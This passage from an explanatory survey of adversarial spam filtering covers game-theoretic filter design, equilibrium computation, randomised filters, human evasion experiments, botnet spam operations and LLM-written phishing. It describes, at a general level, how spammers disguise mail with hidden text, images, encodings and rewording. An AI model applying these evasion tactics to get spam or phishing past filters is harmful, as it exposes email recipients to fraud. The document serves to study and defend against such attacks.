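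The classifier takes its weights entirely from the designer's cost table and uses the labelled reviews only to set the cut-off. This explains why a hybrid that mixed the SVM's learned weights into the table, then set the cut-off as before, did better over a wide range of settings. At one extreme, the hybrid is an ordinary SVM with a stricter cut-off.

### Smoother spammers

Brückner and Scheffer kept the two nested problems but changed the inner one so that it had a simple solution. Their senders can alter a message by any amount in any direction, including by fractions of a word, and are penalized for the squared distance. The best response is then to move the message in the direction that changes the score fastest, so the only unknown for each message is how far it moves. The nested problems become a single problem with one equation per message, which standard software can handle. The software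 finds only a local optimum, so a better filter may exist.

They tried three kinds of sender:

- A worst-case sender wants whatever hurts the filter most.
- A linear sender always gains from a lower score, however low it already is. This version is equivalent to an SVM that demands a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail, much like the hybrid's stricter threshold.
- A logistic sender gains a lot from lowering a high score but almost nothing once the message looks clearly legitimate.

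The logistic version behaved most like real email. At one setting, the model predicted that senders would add 7.1 words to the average spam message and delete 8.7. It predicted no changes to legitimate messages, even though it did not rule them out.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on real mail that arrived later, not on simulated disguises. They used four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails. For training, they repeatedly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in each collection. They split the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive blocks. The table shows the number of blocks, out of 80, in which each version did significantly better or worse than another method. The last column refers to an earlier model in which both players move at once. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) covers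 this type of game at length.

| Sender in the model | Against an SVM | Against logistic regression | Against simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse | 16 better, 14 worse |
| Linear | 54 better, 6 worse | 48 better, 6 worse | 17 better, 33 worse |
| Worst-case | 50 better, 8 worse | 29 better, 0 worse | 2 better, 57 worse |

Planning for some response from senders clearly helped, and assuming the worst possible response helped least. The advantage was largest when training mail was scarce and shrank as the training set grew to 3,200 messages, while the extra computing time increased. A large email provider with millions of labelled messages might therefore gain little. There was also hardly any difference on the one collection that covered only about three months, probably because the mail had little time to change. Spam also changes for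 reasons other than evasion, so these results measure how well the filters work on later mail, which depends only partly on spammers' responses.

Li and Vorobeychik later found that their integer program did significantly better than the linear and logistic versions, but they tested all of them against the simulated spammer that the integer program assumes. They also objected that a model that allows fractions of a word does not fit filters that only record whether a word is present.

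Heuristic search is another option. Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate strategies and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. They also reversed the order of play so that the spammer commits first. The designer then trains the filter as usual on the altered mail, and the search only has to cover the spammer's options. The search isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. Brückner and Scheffer also argued that the designer should move first in the model, because spammers can probe the filter before they act.

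### Non-linear filters

For a neural filter, even the spammer's response is hard to compute. A common shortcut replaces the yes-or-no outcome of whether a message passes with the filter's score, then uses gradient ascent to increase that score minus the cost of the disguise. The simulated spammer may then make a message look far more legitimate than it needs to, or stop before it gets through. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) instead addresses the original problem of passing at the lowest cost. It sets adjustable penalties for violating two requirements, that the message must pass and that the disguise must be worth its cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the disguise and raising the penalty for whichever requirement the disguise violates.

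This method finds the best response if every local optimum is also a global one, which is rarely true of neural networks. A final check discards any disguise that fails to pass the filter or costs too much, so the results can omit successful disguises but include no false ones. The better of two such methods is therefore the one that finds more. On small neural networks trained on nine datasets, this method found more successful disguises than the shortcut for eight of the datasets. On one set of credit records, it changed the outcome for 20.9% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the shortcut.

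Geary and colleagues also changed how the classifier learns from these responses. Ordinary retraining treats the current disguises as fixed at each step. Their method estimates how the disguises would shift if the weights changed slightly and includes that effect in the slope. It therefore searches directly for the first mover's best choice, but each step requires extra calculations with second derivatives.

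The gains are less consistent than the paper describes. Its training method had the highest accuracy on altered data in six of the nine datasets and tied with ordinary training in a seventh, but some of the leads were smaller than the margin of error. On a dataset about mobile phones, it reached 64.5%, while retraining with the same improved responses but without the extra term reached 86.0%. None of the nine datasets contains email, and the accuracy figures count only alterations that one of the two approximate methods found.

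## What can stand in for an equilibrium that cannot be computed?

A designer who commits to a filter first only has to predict the spammer's reply. If both players choose at the same time, or keep adjusting to each other, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many strategies has such an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but it can be hard to find.

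### Why the search is hopeless in general

With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible messages and 256 possible filters. A complete strategy for the spammer assigns a replacement to each of the eight messages, which gives 8⁸ strategies, or about 17 million. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that the number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features. When one player's gain does not equal the other's loss, the best general algorithms they knew of take time exponential in the number of strategies, and therefore triply exponential in the number of features. An algorithm that needs 2ᵏ steps for k filters would need 2²⁵⁶ steps for three features, a number with 78 digits.

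A correlated equilibrium is a looser solution in which a neutral party draws a pair of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to use, and neither player gains by disobeying. Algorithms can find one in time polynomial in the number of strategies, but that number is doubly exponential, so the looser solution helps less than the polynomial bound suggests.

Dalvi and colleagues found one exception, a game in which turning one message into another either has a cost of 1 or is impossible for the spammer. They state, but omit the proof for lack of space, that this game always has a Nash equilibrium and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. However, thirty features already allow more than a billion messages, and the calculation needs the exact probability of each one, which neither player has. The exception also excludes a spammer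 whose cost rises with each added word.

### Almost an equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium allows each player a small regret, ε:

filter's utility ≥ the best it could get against this spammer − ε

spammer's utility ≥ the best available against this filter − ε

If working out and adopting a new strategy costs more than ε, neither player has a reason to change. But the pair of strategies may not resemble any exact equilibrium, and a choice that barely matters to one player can matter a great deal to the other. Suppose delivery is worth 20 to the spammer and the cheapest disguise costs 19.5. The spammer earns 0.5 by using the disguise and nothing by sending the original message, so both choices are acceptable when ε = 1. However, the filter misses the disguised message and catches the original.

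The size of ε also matters, because a value that sounds small can still allow the filter to block legitimate mail. At the harshest penalty in the 2004 experiments, blocking one more legitimate message out of the 2,893 messages in Ling-Spam lowers the filter's average utility by about 0.35, so an ε of 0.4 would allow that error.

### Taking turns

Dalvi and colleagues replaced the equilibrium with a sequence of moves in which each player responds to the other's last move. They ran this repeated game on Ling-Spam with a spammer who could add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions and computed the best disguises against the copy. The filter's designer then corrected for those disguises. The copies performed about as well as the real filters, so the spammer was not computing disguises against a much weaker filter.

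The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but with the harshest penalty the players never reached an equilibrium. The filter's utility alternated between two values because the same words kept losing and regaining their usefulness to spammers. For example, a word might occur in 10% of spam and 25% of legitimate mail, so that adding it lowers a message's score by 1.10. If spammers add it to half of the spam that lacks it, it then occurs in 55% of spam. After retraining, adding the word raises the score by about 1.30, so spammers stop adding it. It again occurs in only 10% of spam, and after the next retraining, adding it lowers the score again.

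*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar cycle occurs in a simple model. The attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount, and a feature is weak if this shift can cancel or reverse its average difference between the two classes. Suppose a feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 2. The attacker swaps the averages, the retrained classifier reverses the feature's weight, and the attacker then shifts the feature the other way. With enough weak features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never settles.

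Yet this game has an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores the weak features, so taking turns can fail to find an equilibrium even when one exists. Balcan and colleagues showed that a designer can obtain such a classifier by training each candidate against the attacker's response to that candidate. Their attacker alters both classes and wants exactly the opposite of what the designer wants, so the proof does not cover spam directly. For spam filters, another way to prevent the cycle is to retrain on all the disguises found so far, because the training data then still links a word to spam after spammers stop exploiting it.

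### A smaller set of filters

Equilibria are easier to compute if the designer can ignore most filters without losing anything. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved that this is possible in a game where an attack v brings the attacker a reward R(v) and detection reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount c. The designer's loss is the attacker's payoff plus a penalty for false alarms.

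In equilibrium, the filter must catch an attack at least as often as any less rewarding one. A designer can produce any such pattern by blocking every message whose reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold, so the designer needs no other filters. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ filters, but at most 1,025 thresholds that differ in their effect.

The smaller game has the same equilibria as a game in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. The designer's loss from false alarms depends only on the filter and on normal users, so adding an equal gain to the attacker's payoff produces such a game without changing what the attacker does. Linear programming can solve such games in polynomial time, and Dritsoula and colleagues gave a faster algorithm that finds every equilibrium.

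In one of their examples, rewards rise in steps of 1 and the penalty for detection is 120. In the solution, the designer uses each threshold within the range that matters with probability 1/120. An attack worth 1 more is therefore 1/120 more likely to be caught, so the expected penalty rises by 1 and cancels the extra reward. Over the same range, the attacker imitates normal users, choosing each reward in proportion to how often they produce it, so the designer gains nothing by shifting the thresholds. A fixed threshold would not be stable, because the attacker could stay just below it.

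Two obstacles limit the use of this result for spam. The algorithm is polynomial in the number of distinct rewards, which can itself be exponential in the number of features. More seriously, the model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This is reasonable for a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it does not describe a filter that blocks an email before anyone receives it. A blocked spammer loses the value of delivery, which varies with the message, whereas the proof relies on a fixed penalty for detection. Dritsoula and colleagues thought the result could be extended to varying penalties but did not work out how.

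### One equilibrium instead of several

A game can also have several equilibria. If the designer plays a strategy from one and the spammer plays a strategy from another, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium when both players move at the same time.

As in the version where the designer moves first, senders pay a penalty for the squared size of their changes, and the designer pays one for large weights. An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex and the penalties are strongly convex, as they are in common training methods. To make it unique, the two players' losses must also curve in the same way, and the penalties must be strong enough. If all messages count equally, the condition for the logistic version is:

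ρ(filter) · ρ(senders) ≥ 1

Here ρ(filter) scales the penalty on weights and ρ(senders) scales the penalty on changes to messages. If senders can change their mail easily, ρ(senders) is small, and the designer has to keep the weights closer to zero. The theorem replaced a 2009 version after co-author Kanzow found a flaw in the earlier proof.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on 400 emails at a time, runs from different random starting points reached the same solution even when the product was only a quarter of the required value. When the product was much lower, some runs failed to converge or headed towards different equilibria.

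Brückner and colleagues then measured how much performance a filter loses by preparing for an opponent who might be absent. The figures are F-measures for logistic regression, with and without the game, on two of their four email collections.

| Collection and filter | Senders change nothing | Senders play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Email provider, equilibrium | 0.924 | 0.925 |
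| Mailing lists, ordinary | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists, equilibrium | 0.984 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter loses more against passive senders than it gains against active ones, but on the mailing lists it protects against active senders while losing almost nothing against passive ones.

Real mail that arrived later gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a simulated spammer. Across 80 blocks of such mail, the equilibrium version of an SVM did significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 65 and worse in 2. It also beat, by 57 blocks to 3, an SVM built for the worst case, in which senders delete the 25 words whose loss hurts the filter most. As with filters that move first, planning for senders who pursue their own interests worked better than planning for senders who only want to do damage.

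Training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter, and the benefit again shrank as the training set grew. The designer also has to guess how freely senders will change their mail, which the model represents as ρ(senders). Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this value from the most recent mail available, but changing it made almost no difference to results on that mail, even though it did affect results on later mail.

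*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) gives up the guarantee of a unique equilibrium to keep the standard SVM. It argues that an SVM rarely has more than one solution in practice, and that altering it to force uniqueness might produce a worse filter.

### Choosing a filter at random

A designer who cannot compute an equilibrium over all filters might still gain by switching unpredictably between two. Vorobeychik and Li worked out how often to use each. As before, Δ is the share of messages on which the filters disagree and p the probability of using the first. A targeted attacker prepares one message that is certain to pass a chosen filter and passes the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attack then succeeds with probability:

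p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) if the attacker prepares for the first filter

(1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) if the attacker prepares for the second

The designer minimizes the larger of these by setting p to ½, regardless of how accurate the filters are. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. This is weak protection if both filters are accurate. Two filters that each misclassify 5% of messages can disagree on at most 10%, so at least 95% of targeted attacks still succeed.

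Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages regardless of the filter, the designer should usually use the more accurate filter every time, though not when it is much easier for attackers to manipulate. Vorobeychik and Li thought that spam tends to be indiscriminate, while phishing aimed at one person is more targeted.

In their simplest model, the designer gives some weight to making the filter hard to copy and the rest to accuracy. As the gap between the two filters' error rates grows, the best policy switches abruptly from mixing them equally to using only the better one. If the filters disagree on 10% of messages and difficulty of copying has a weight of 0.2, the switch happens when their error rates differ by 2.5 percentage points.

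Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found more reason to randomise. In their game, the designer announces a mixture of filters, and each sender responds to it without knowing which filter will judge the message. The best mixture can never do worse than the best single filter, because a mixture may put all its probability on one filter. Geary and Gouk identified three ways it can do better. The table applies them to a spammer who earns 20 from delivery and faces two equally likely filters. In each case, the spammer would always have got through if either filter had been used alone.

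| Effect | Cost of passing one filter | Cost of passing both | Spammer's best reply | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 8 | 19 | pass one, for an average profit of 2 | 50% |
| Deterrence | 12 | 25 | send the original | 0% |
| Settling | 0, already passes | 12 | change nothing | 50% |

The same effects harm legitimate senders who would otherwise edit a message to get it through, so a mixture of two filters helps only if it stops more spam than legitimate mail. Both filters should be accurate, but they should be vulnerable to different disguises.

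Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about houses, credit and card fraud. Accuracy improved by up to 15, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively over the best single tree. The gain varied with the difficulty of altering the data, and it disappeared when altering the data was very easy or very hard. Adding more trees helped little. Geary and Gouk could not check every possible mixture, so they scored 2,000 random ones, and better mixtures may exist.

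They also compared randomising with keeping one fixed tree secret. Secrecy worked at least as well at first, but on the card fraud data it lost its advantage once senders had pooled 100 observations. The mixture remained effective because senders cannot learn which tree comes next, however much they observe. This matters for spam because spammers can test messages and share what they learn. Vorobeychik and Li's indiscriminate attackers do not tailor their attacks in this way, which is why randomising does so little against them.

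### Are weaker goals easier?

If the best filter is too hard to find, a designer might settle for one that no small change would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies this goal in the game of Hardt and colleagues, where finding the global optimum is NP-hard. A filter is a strategic local optimum if no change to its label for a single message would improve its accuracy after senders respond.

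Finding such a filter is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of problems in which it is easy to check whether a small change improves a solution, but the chain of improvements can be extremely long. Unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, no method can always find a strategic local optimum that quickly. This holds even if the designer knows the correct label of every message and the costs behave like ordinary distances.

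The proof starts from the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each link becomes a legitimate message that a more common spam message can imitate, so accepting the legitimate message directly does more harm than good. Each node becomes a spam message that the senders of its links' legitimate messages can imitate. Accepting a node's message lets in that spam but also helps those senders. With suitable message frequencies, the filter's accuracy rises exactly when the weight between the groups does.

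Like the knapsack result, this result is about the worst case. It also concerns a designer who can label each message separately. The local optima that training software finds are different because the small changes are to a filter's weights, and each change can affect many messages at once.

Performative stability is another weaker goal. A filter is stable if it is the best filter for the mail that arrives while it is in use, so retraining on that mail would not change it. A designer looking for the best first move considers how the mail would change under every other filter, but one looking for a stable filter takes the current mail as given. A stable filter therefore corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, and the obvious way to look for one is to retrain until the filter stops changing.

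Whether this works depends on a ratio:

ρ = L · β / α

L measures how much the mail shifts when the filter's weights shift, β how sensitive the slope of the loss is to such changes, and α how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable filter by at most ρ. Ten rounds shrink that distance by a factor of about 1,000 at ρ = 0.5, but may shrink it by only 10% at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1, a weight can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, much like the good words in the 2004 game.

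Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could succeed where retraining fails. They call a filter ε-stable if, roughly, retraining on its current mail could reduce the loss by at most ε. Finding such a filter is PPAD-hard even when ρ is slightly above 1. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game, which always exists but which nobody knows a fast general method for finding. The result holds even for squared loss and mail that shifts linearly with the weights. For ε = 0.001, hard cases occur with ρ at most 1.07.

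Fast algorithms still exist for ρ in a narrow range just above 1. One, from the same paper, works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about ε⁴. Beyond this range, any method that learns only by deploying filters and retraining on the resulting mail can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of weights. That lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. A designer can force ρ below 1 by penalizing the weights more strongly, which increases α, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

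The theory fits spam imperfectly because it assumes mail shifts smoothly. In the three-word example, a tiny change in one weight could make the spammer switch disguises, so L has no finite value for that message. A large and varied stream of mail may respond more smoothly.

The hard cases also differ from a standard filtering game, in which the designer chooses only the filter and the spammer's costs are fixed. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable filter is PPAD-hard when the designer can also influence those costs, for example through audits or penalties, and both players must choose from given sets of strategies. Whether the standard game is as hard is still an open question, and they suspect it may be easier.

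## How do people fall short when they try to evade a filter?

Most of the methods described so far assume that spammers look for the best disguise, even if their search is only approximate. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) tested how people actually disguise spam in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, which they describe as the first study of human subjects trying to evade a learned spam filter.

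### The 2016 experiment

The researchers recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person did at most two tasks, and together they did 482. In each task, the participant had 20 attempts to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing messages so that it would get past a hidden filter while staying close to the original. The first five were for practice. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with 500 yes-or-no word features, and it was about 91% accurate on ordinary test mail.

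After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked the message. A blocked message scored zero, and one that passed scored:

score = 100 · e^(−1.5c)

Here c is the cost of the changes. The best score determined the payment, from $1 to $5. Each task used one of two cost rules, chosen at random. One rule counted every changed feature. The other did not count swaps between a word and its synonyms, or between spellings that differ by one or two characters, as in the cost function that Li and Vorobeychik proposed in 2014. Participants did not know which rule applied. A plain count of changes could only give scores of 100, 22, 5 and so on, but the researchers' example screen shows a score of 57, so they must have rescaled the count in a way they don't explain.

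In some tasks, also chosen at random, the filter gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Because some messages were much harder to disguise than others, Ke and colleagues rescaled the results so that the worst submission for each message scored 10 and the best scored 100.

### What wrong answers did

Participants scored an average of 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it. A blocked submission scores 10, so these averages are 16.87 and 10.29 points above the minimum.

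The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it, but these figures understate how much worse people did with noise. Random errors alone should have lowered the share blocked from 77% to about 72%, because most of them turn a block into a pass. For the noisy filter to block 82%, the underlying filter must have rejected about 90% of what people wrote, so their success rate against it fell from 23% to about 10%.

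Ke and colleagues also estimated that, in the noisy tasks, a wrong answer to the previous submission multiplied the odds of a block by more than 20. Each wrong answer so far multiplied them by about 1.5, which cancelled out the benefit of roughly one submission's practice. This is likely because about nine in ten wrong answers let a bad disguise through, and participants then built on it.

A spammer who knew about the noise could have exploited it by submitting the original message unchanged every time. Any copy that got through would have earned the maximum score. Each of the 15 attempts that counted would have had a 10% chance of passing, giving a 79% chance that at least one got through. Nobody had told the participants about the noise, so this was not an obvious strategy for them, but it is close to what bulk mailers already do. The noise would also lower the filter's accuracy on ordinary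 mail from 91% to about 83%.

Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of noise and weighing its benefit against this loss of accuracy. They note that earlier work on randomised defences mostly assumed a fully rational attacker, whereas in their experiment noise helped by making it harder for people to learn.

### How people edited

Participants made about 48 edits per submission without noise and 46 with it. Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of all edits, while substitutions of one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these small substitutions were accidental, because many unrelated short words differ by only two letters. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. The 2004 experiments modeled a spammer who swaps synonyms, which these participants rarely did.

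Free swaps raised the average score by 25% when the filter was reliable, but by 3% when it was noisy, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants facing the noisy filter also used swaps for a smaller share of their edits (47% compared with 52%), so they had less to gain when swaps were free.

With practice, participants got more messages past the filter, but there was little sign that the messages that passed scored any higher, which suggests that participants had not learned to evade it more efficiently. Lowd and Meek's search, by contrast, keeps reducing the changes to a message after it passes.

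People spent more time on the next attempt after their score improved, and they did better on it. They spent less time after several blocked submissions in a row, when more thought would presumably have helped most. Ke and colleagues suggest that success motivates people to engage with the task. But success was not randomly assigned, so capable participants may have been more likely both to improve and to keep working.

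Messages were harder to disguise when more of their words were features of the filter. The researchers estimated that raising that share by 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of a message being blocked by about 2.2. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's simulations, in which filters with more features did better against evasion. The estimate is based on only ten messages, though, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how easy they were to disguise.

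### A model of the participants

Ke and colleagues then built a model that imitates this behaviour without assuming that anyone optimises. For each of the filter's 500 words, a separate SVM predicts whether the participant will add or remove that word in the next submission. The inputs include the previous two submissions, their results and the participant's demographic details. Further SVMs predict whether the participant will replace a deleted word. Starting from the original message, the model generates a sequence of submissions, which the researchers scored as they had scored the real ones.

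| Filter and source of scores | Every change counts | Free swaps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, participants | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| No noise, model | 28.63 | 31.61 | 29.94 |
| Noise, participants | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |
| Noise, model | 20.51 | 21.08 | 20.75 |

The model reproduces the main effect of noise and the finding that free swaps bring almost no benefit when noise is present. It underestimates their benefit without noise, predicting 10% instead of 25%. Its individual predictions were more than 97% accurate, but most of the 500 words stay the same from one submission to the next, so a model that always predicted no change would also be right most of the time. Ke and colleagues considered accuracy an insufficient test, so they compared the scores.

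The model's main limitation for a filter designer is that it is tied to one list of words. It can react to different outputs from a filter with the same features, but the designer would need new data on how people respond to a filter with new features.

### How far from optimal were they?

We cannot tell from the experiment how far participants fell short of the optimal disguise, because its scale runs only from the worst submission to the best. An average of 26.87 means that most submissions were much worse than the best, but the best may also have been far from optimal. The researchers knew the filter's weights, so they could have used the dynamic program from 2004 to find the optimal disguise and compare the submissions with it.

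Lack of skill only partly explains the low scores. Participants had 20 tests and didn't know the cost rule, while Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer knew the costs and typically used thousands of tests. Even a perfect reasoner would have struggled to find a near-optimal disguise under the participants' conditions.

A later experiment compared people with algorithms, though on film reviews instead of spam. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 people to replace single words in a review so that a neural network would mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. They were supposed to preserve the review's meaning and keep it grammatical. Four published algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews, and other people judged whether the altered reviews still expressed the original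 opinion.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful attacks that kept the opinion | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed far fewer queries but often spoiled the message. If the opinion in a review corresponds to the sales pitch in spam, many of their successes would have been useless to a spammer. The query count also makes them look more efficient than they were, because the screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and Mozes and colleagues did not count the queries needed to produce the highlighting. Participants succeeded 86% of the time when they could ignore meaning and grammar, so the task was hard mainly because they had to preserve the text. Researchers with experience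 in language processing did even worse than the paid participants.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that people replaced sentiment words more often than the algorithms did and chose more common words as replacements. Their replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of most algorithms. Replacing sentiment words is an efficient way to change the classifier's label, but it may also explain why the opinion expressed in the text so often changed too.

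### Evidence from real spammers

Ke and colleagues assumed that real spammers also evade filters largely by hand, since they knew of no general-purpose tool for doing so. Evidence from 2010 suggests that at least some of the work was already automatic. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues analysed 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of infected computers that its operators rented out to spammers. Each control server ran SpamAssassin and automatically tested customers' message templates, which customers could adjust until they passed. Each infected computer then filled in parts of the template differently for every email.

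A spammer with a private copy of a filter can query it with almost no effort and without arousing suspicion, which removes the main practical obstacle to the query-based searches described earlier. But the customer only learns how to pass SpamAssassin, and the recipients' mail providers may use a different filter. It is also unclear how much of the adjustment was automatic. Nothing in the description suggests that, once a template had passed, Cutwail looked for the smallest change that would work.

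The servers' records also show that receiving mail servers accepted only about 30% of 1.7 trillion attempted messages. More than half of the errors came from invalid addresses and another 17% from blacklists of known spam senders, while only 3.5% of mail servers reported that they had flagged the content as spam. Accepted mail could still end up in a spam folder, so these figures don't measure how well the disguises worked, but they do suggest that a spammer with limited time might gain more from a better address list than from a better disguise.

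Customers' results varied widely. One sent about 342,000 messages a day per active computer, while the customer who rented the most servers sent about 2,600. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not explain the variation by where the infected computers were, but they found that the most successful customers had address lists nobody else was using.

Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues, in *The Tricks of the Trade*, looked more closely at the decisions of 17 Cutwail customers between 2007 and 2010. The operators supplied a Russian manual whose formulas for running a campaign were wrong. With the software's default settings, one formula recommended having 6,000 computers online at once, although the manual elsewhere advised 2,000 to 3,000 and customers used 2,500 on average. Iedemska and colleagues concluded that successful spammers relied more on experience than on such guidance. The most successful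 ones also bought most of their infected computers in countries such as India, where they were cheap, while North American ones, which supposedly performed better, cost more. These choices concern sending mail rather than wording it, but they are hard to reconcile with the 2004 model, which assumes a fully informed spammer.

Changes in spam over time are harder to interpret. *"In vivo" spam filtering* explains that spam changes partly because spammers adapt to filters and partly because different products and scams come into fashion. *Botnet Spam Campaigns Can Be Long Lasting*, by Pathak, Qian and colleagues, reports that some campaigns last a long time and that simple alterations to web addresses can hide the fact that two messages belong together. New wording may therefore reflect a response to a filter, a new scam or the same campaign with its details changed.

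### Disguises in recent phishing mail

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024 and scored them with SpamAssassin. In 47% of the emails, the main text was inside an image, where a filter that processes only text cannot detect it. Another 31% used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Only 4% used invisible formatting codes to split up words, and only one email used lookalike letters from another alphabet.

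Broken HTML, the code that controls an email's layout, appeared in 29% of the emails, perhaps to confuse the software that extracts the text. After allowing for the other techniques, it was associated with a SpamAssassin score about 2.2 points higher, while Base64 was associated with a score about 1.9 points lower. Broken HTML therefore probably made these emails easier for this filter to catch. The senders may have been targeting other filters or just writing bad HTML, and the scores come from applying a 2025 version of SpamAssassin's rules to mail from 2024. The sample includes only mail that reached someone who reported it, so it may leave out the least successful disguises.

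About 15% of the emails contained meaningful text that the recipient could not see, such as news articles or passages from Wikipedia. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) describes the same technique. It is a version of adding innocent words, but in the 2004 model each added word reduced the spammer's payoff, whereas hidden words barely weaken the sales pitch. A spammer who can hide a thousand words therefore has little reason to look for the best twenty. If a filter reads text that the recipient never sees, optimal and careless spammers may be hard to tell apart.

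### Better writers or better optimisers?

The best measurement of machine-written spam comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. They studied malicious and unsolicited emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Almost nobody could have used a language model to write spam before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they used the earlier emails to check how often their detectors mistook human writing for a machine's. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that language models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

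The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but they conveyed no more urgency. In Wang's (2025) *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, lead author Wei Hao said that attackers mainly use AI to improve quality "rather than altering attack strategies". But in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao put evading spam filters first, along with reducing errors. Cleaner writing could serve both purposes, and an email's text doesn't show which one its sender intended.

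The evidence for better optimisation is a set of emails that appear to be reworded versions of one another. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which a marketer sends two versions and keeps the one that does better. But the published examples don't show that spammers kept the versions that did better. A spammer who only wanted to avoid sending identical copies would produce the same pattern, as Cutwail's customers did in 2010 with templates. Variants are now very easy to make. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used language models to turn a collection of real emails into 23,100 variants. Barracuda's study also covers only mail that it detected, so the most successful disguises may be missing.

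The evidence so far shows that language models have made spammers better writers, but not whether they have made spammers better at optimising messages to evade filters. The detailed measurements end in April 2025, and practice may have changed since. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) summarised a Barracuda finding that attackers were using language models to produce hidden innocent text on a large scale. The count comes from a vendor, and the summary does not give the share of such emails that got through. Hiding innocent text is an old trick, now used at greater volume, and there is no sign that the attackers searched for the most effective words.

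Spammers also leave much of what language models can do unused. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) generated phishing emails from people's public social media posts and compared them with real ones reported since September 2023. The real targeted emails scored 8.6% on personalisation, compared with 75% to 92% for the generated ones. Limited personalisation may be a sensible choice rather than a failure to optimise, because the extra returns may not justify a bulk mailer's effort in researching each recipient.

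## How can a suboptimal spammer be written into the model?

It is not enough for a designer to expect that spammers will fall short of the optimum, because there are many ways to fall short and each produces different messages. The filter needs to know how likely each disguise is. The sum over possible originals covers every kind of spammer once each original has a weight:

P(x′ | spam) = the sum of q(x → x′) · P(x | spam) over all possible originals x

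The probability that a spammer who starts with x sends x′ is q(x → x′). For the optimal spammer in the 2004 model, q is always 0 or 1. Values between 0 and 1 arise if spammers lack knowledge or computing power, choose inconsistently, or misjudge gains and costs.

The formula also shows how large q must be for a filter to block undisguised spam, which the 2004 filter lets through. In the three-word example, the corrected odds for the undisguised message are 2.7 · q times the threshold, so the filter blocks it only if q is above 37%. For a message whose odds under plain naive Bayes are 20 times the threshold, q would only need to be above 5%.

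### When the designer doesn't know the spammer

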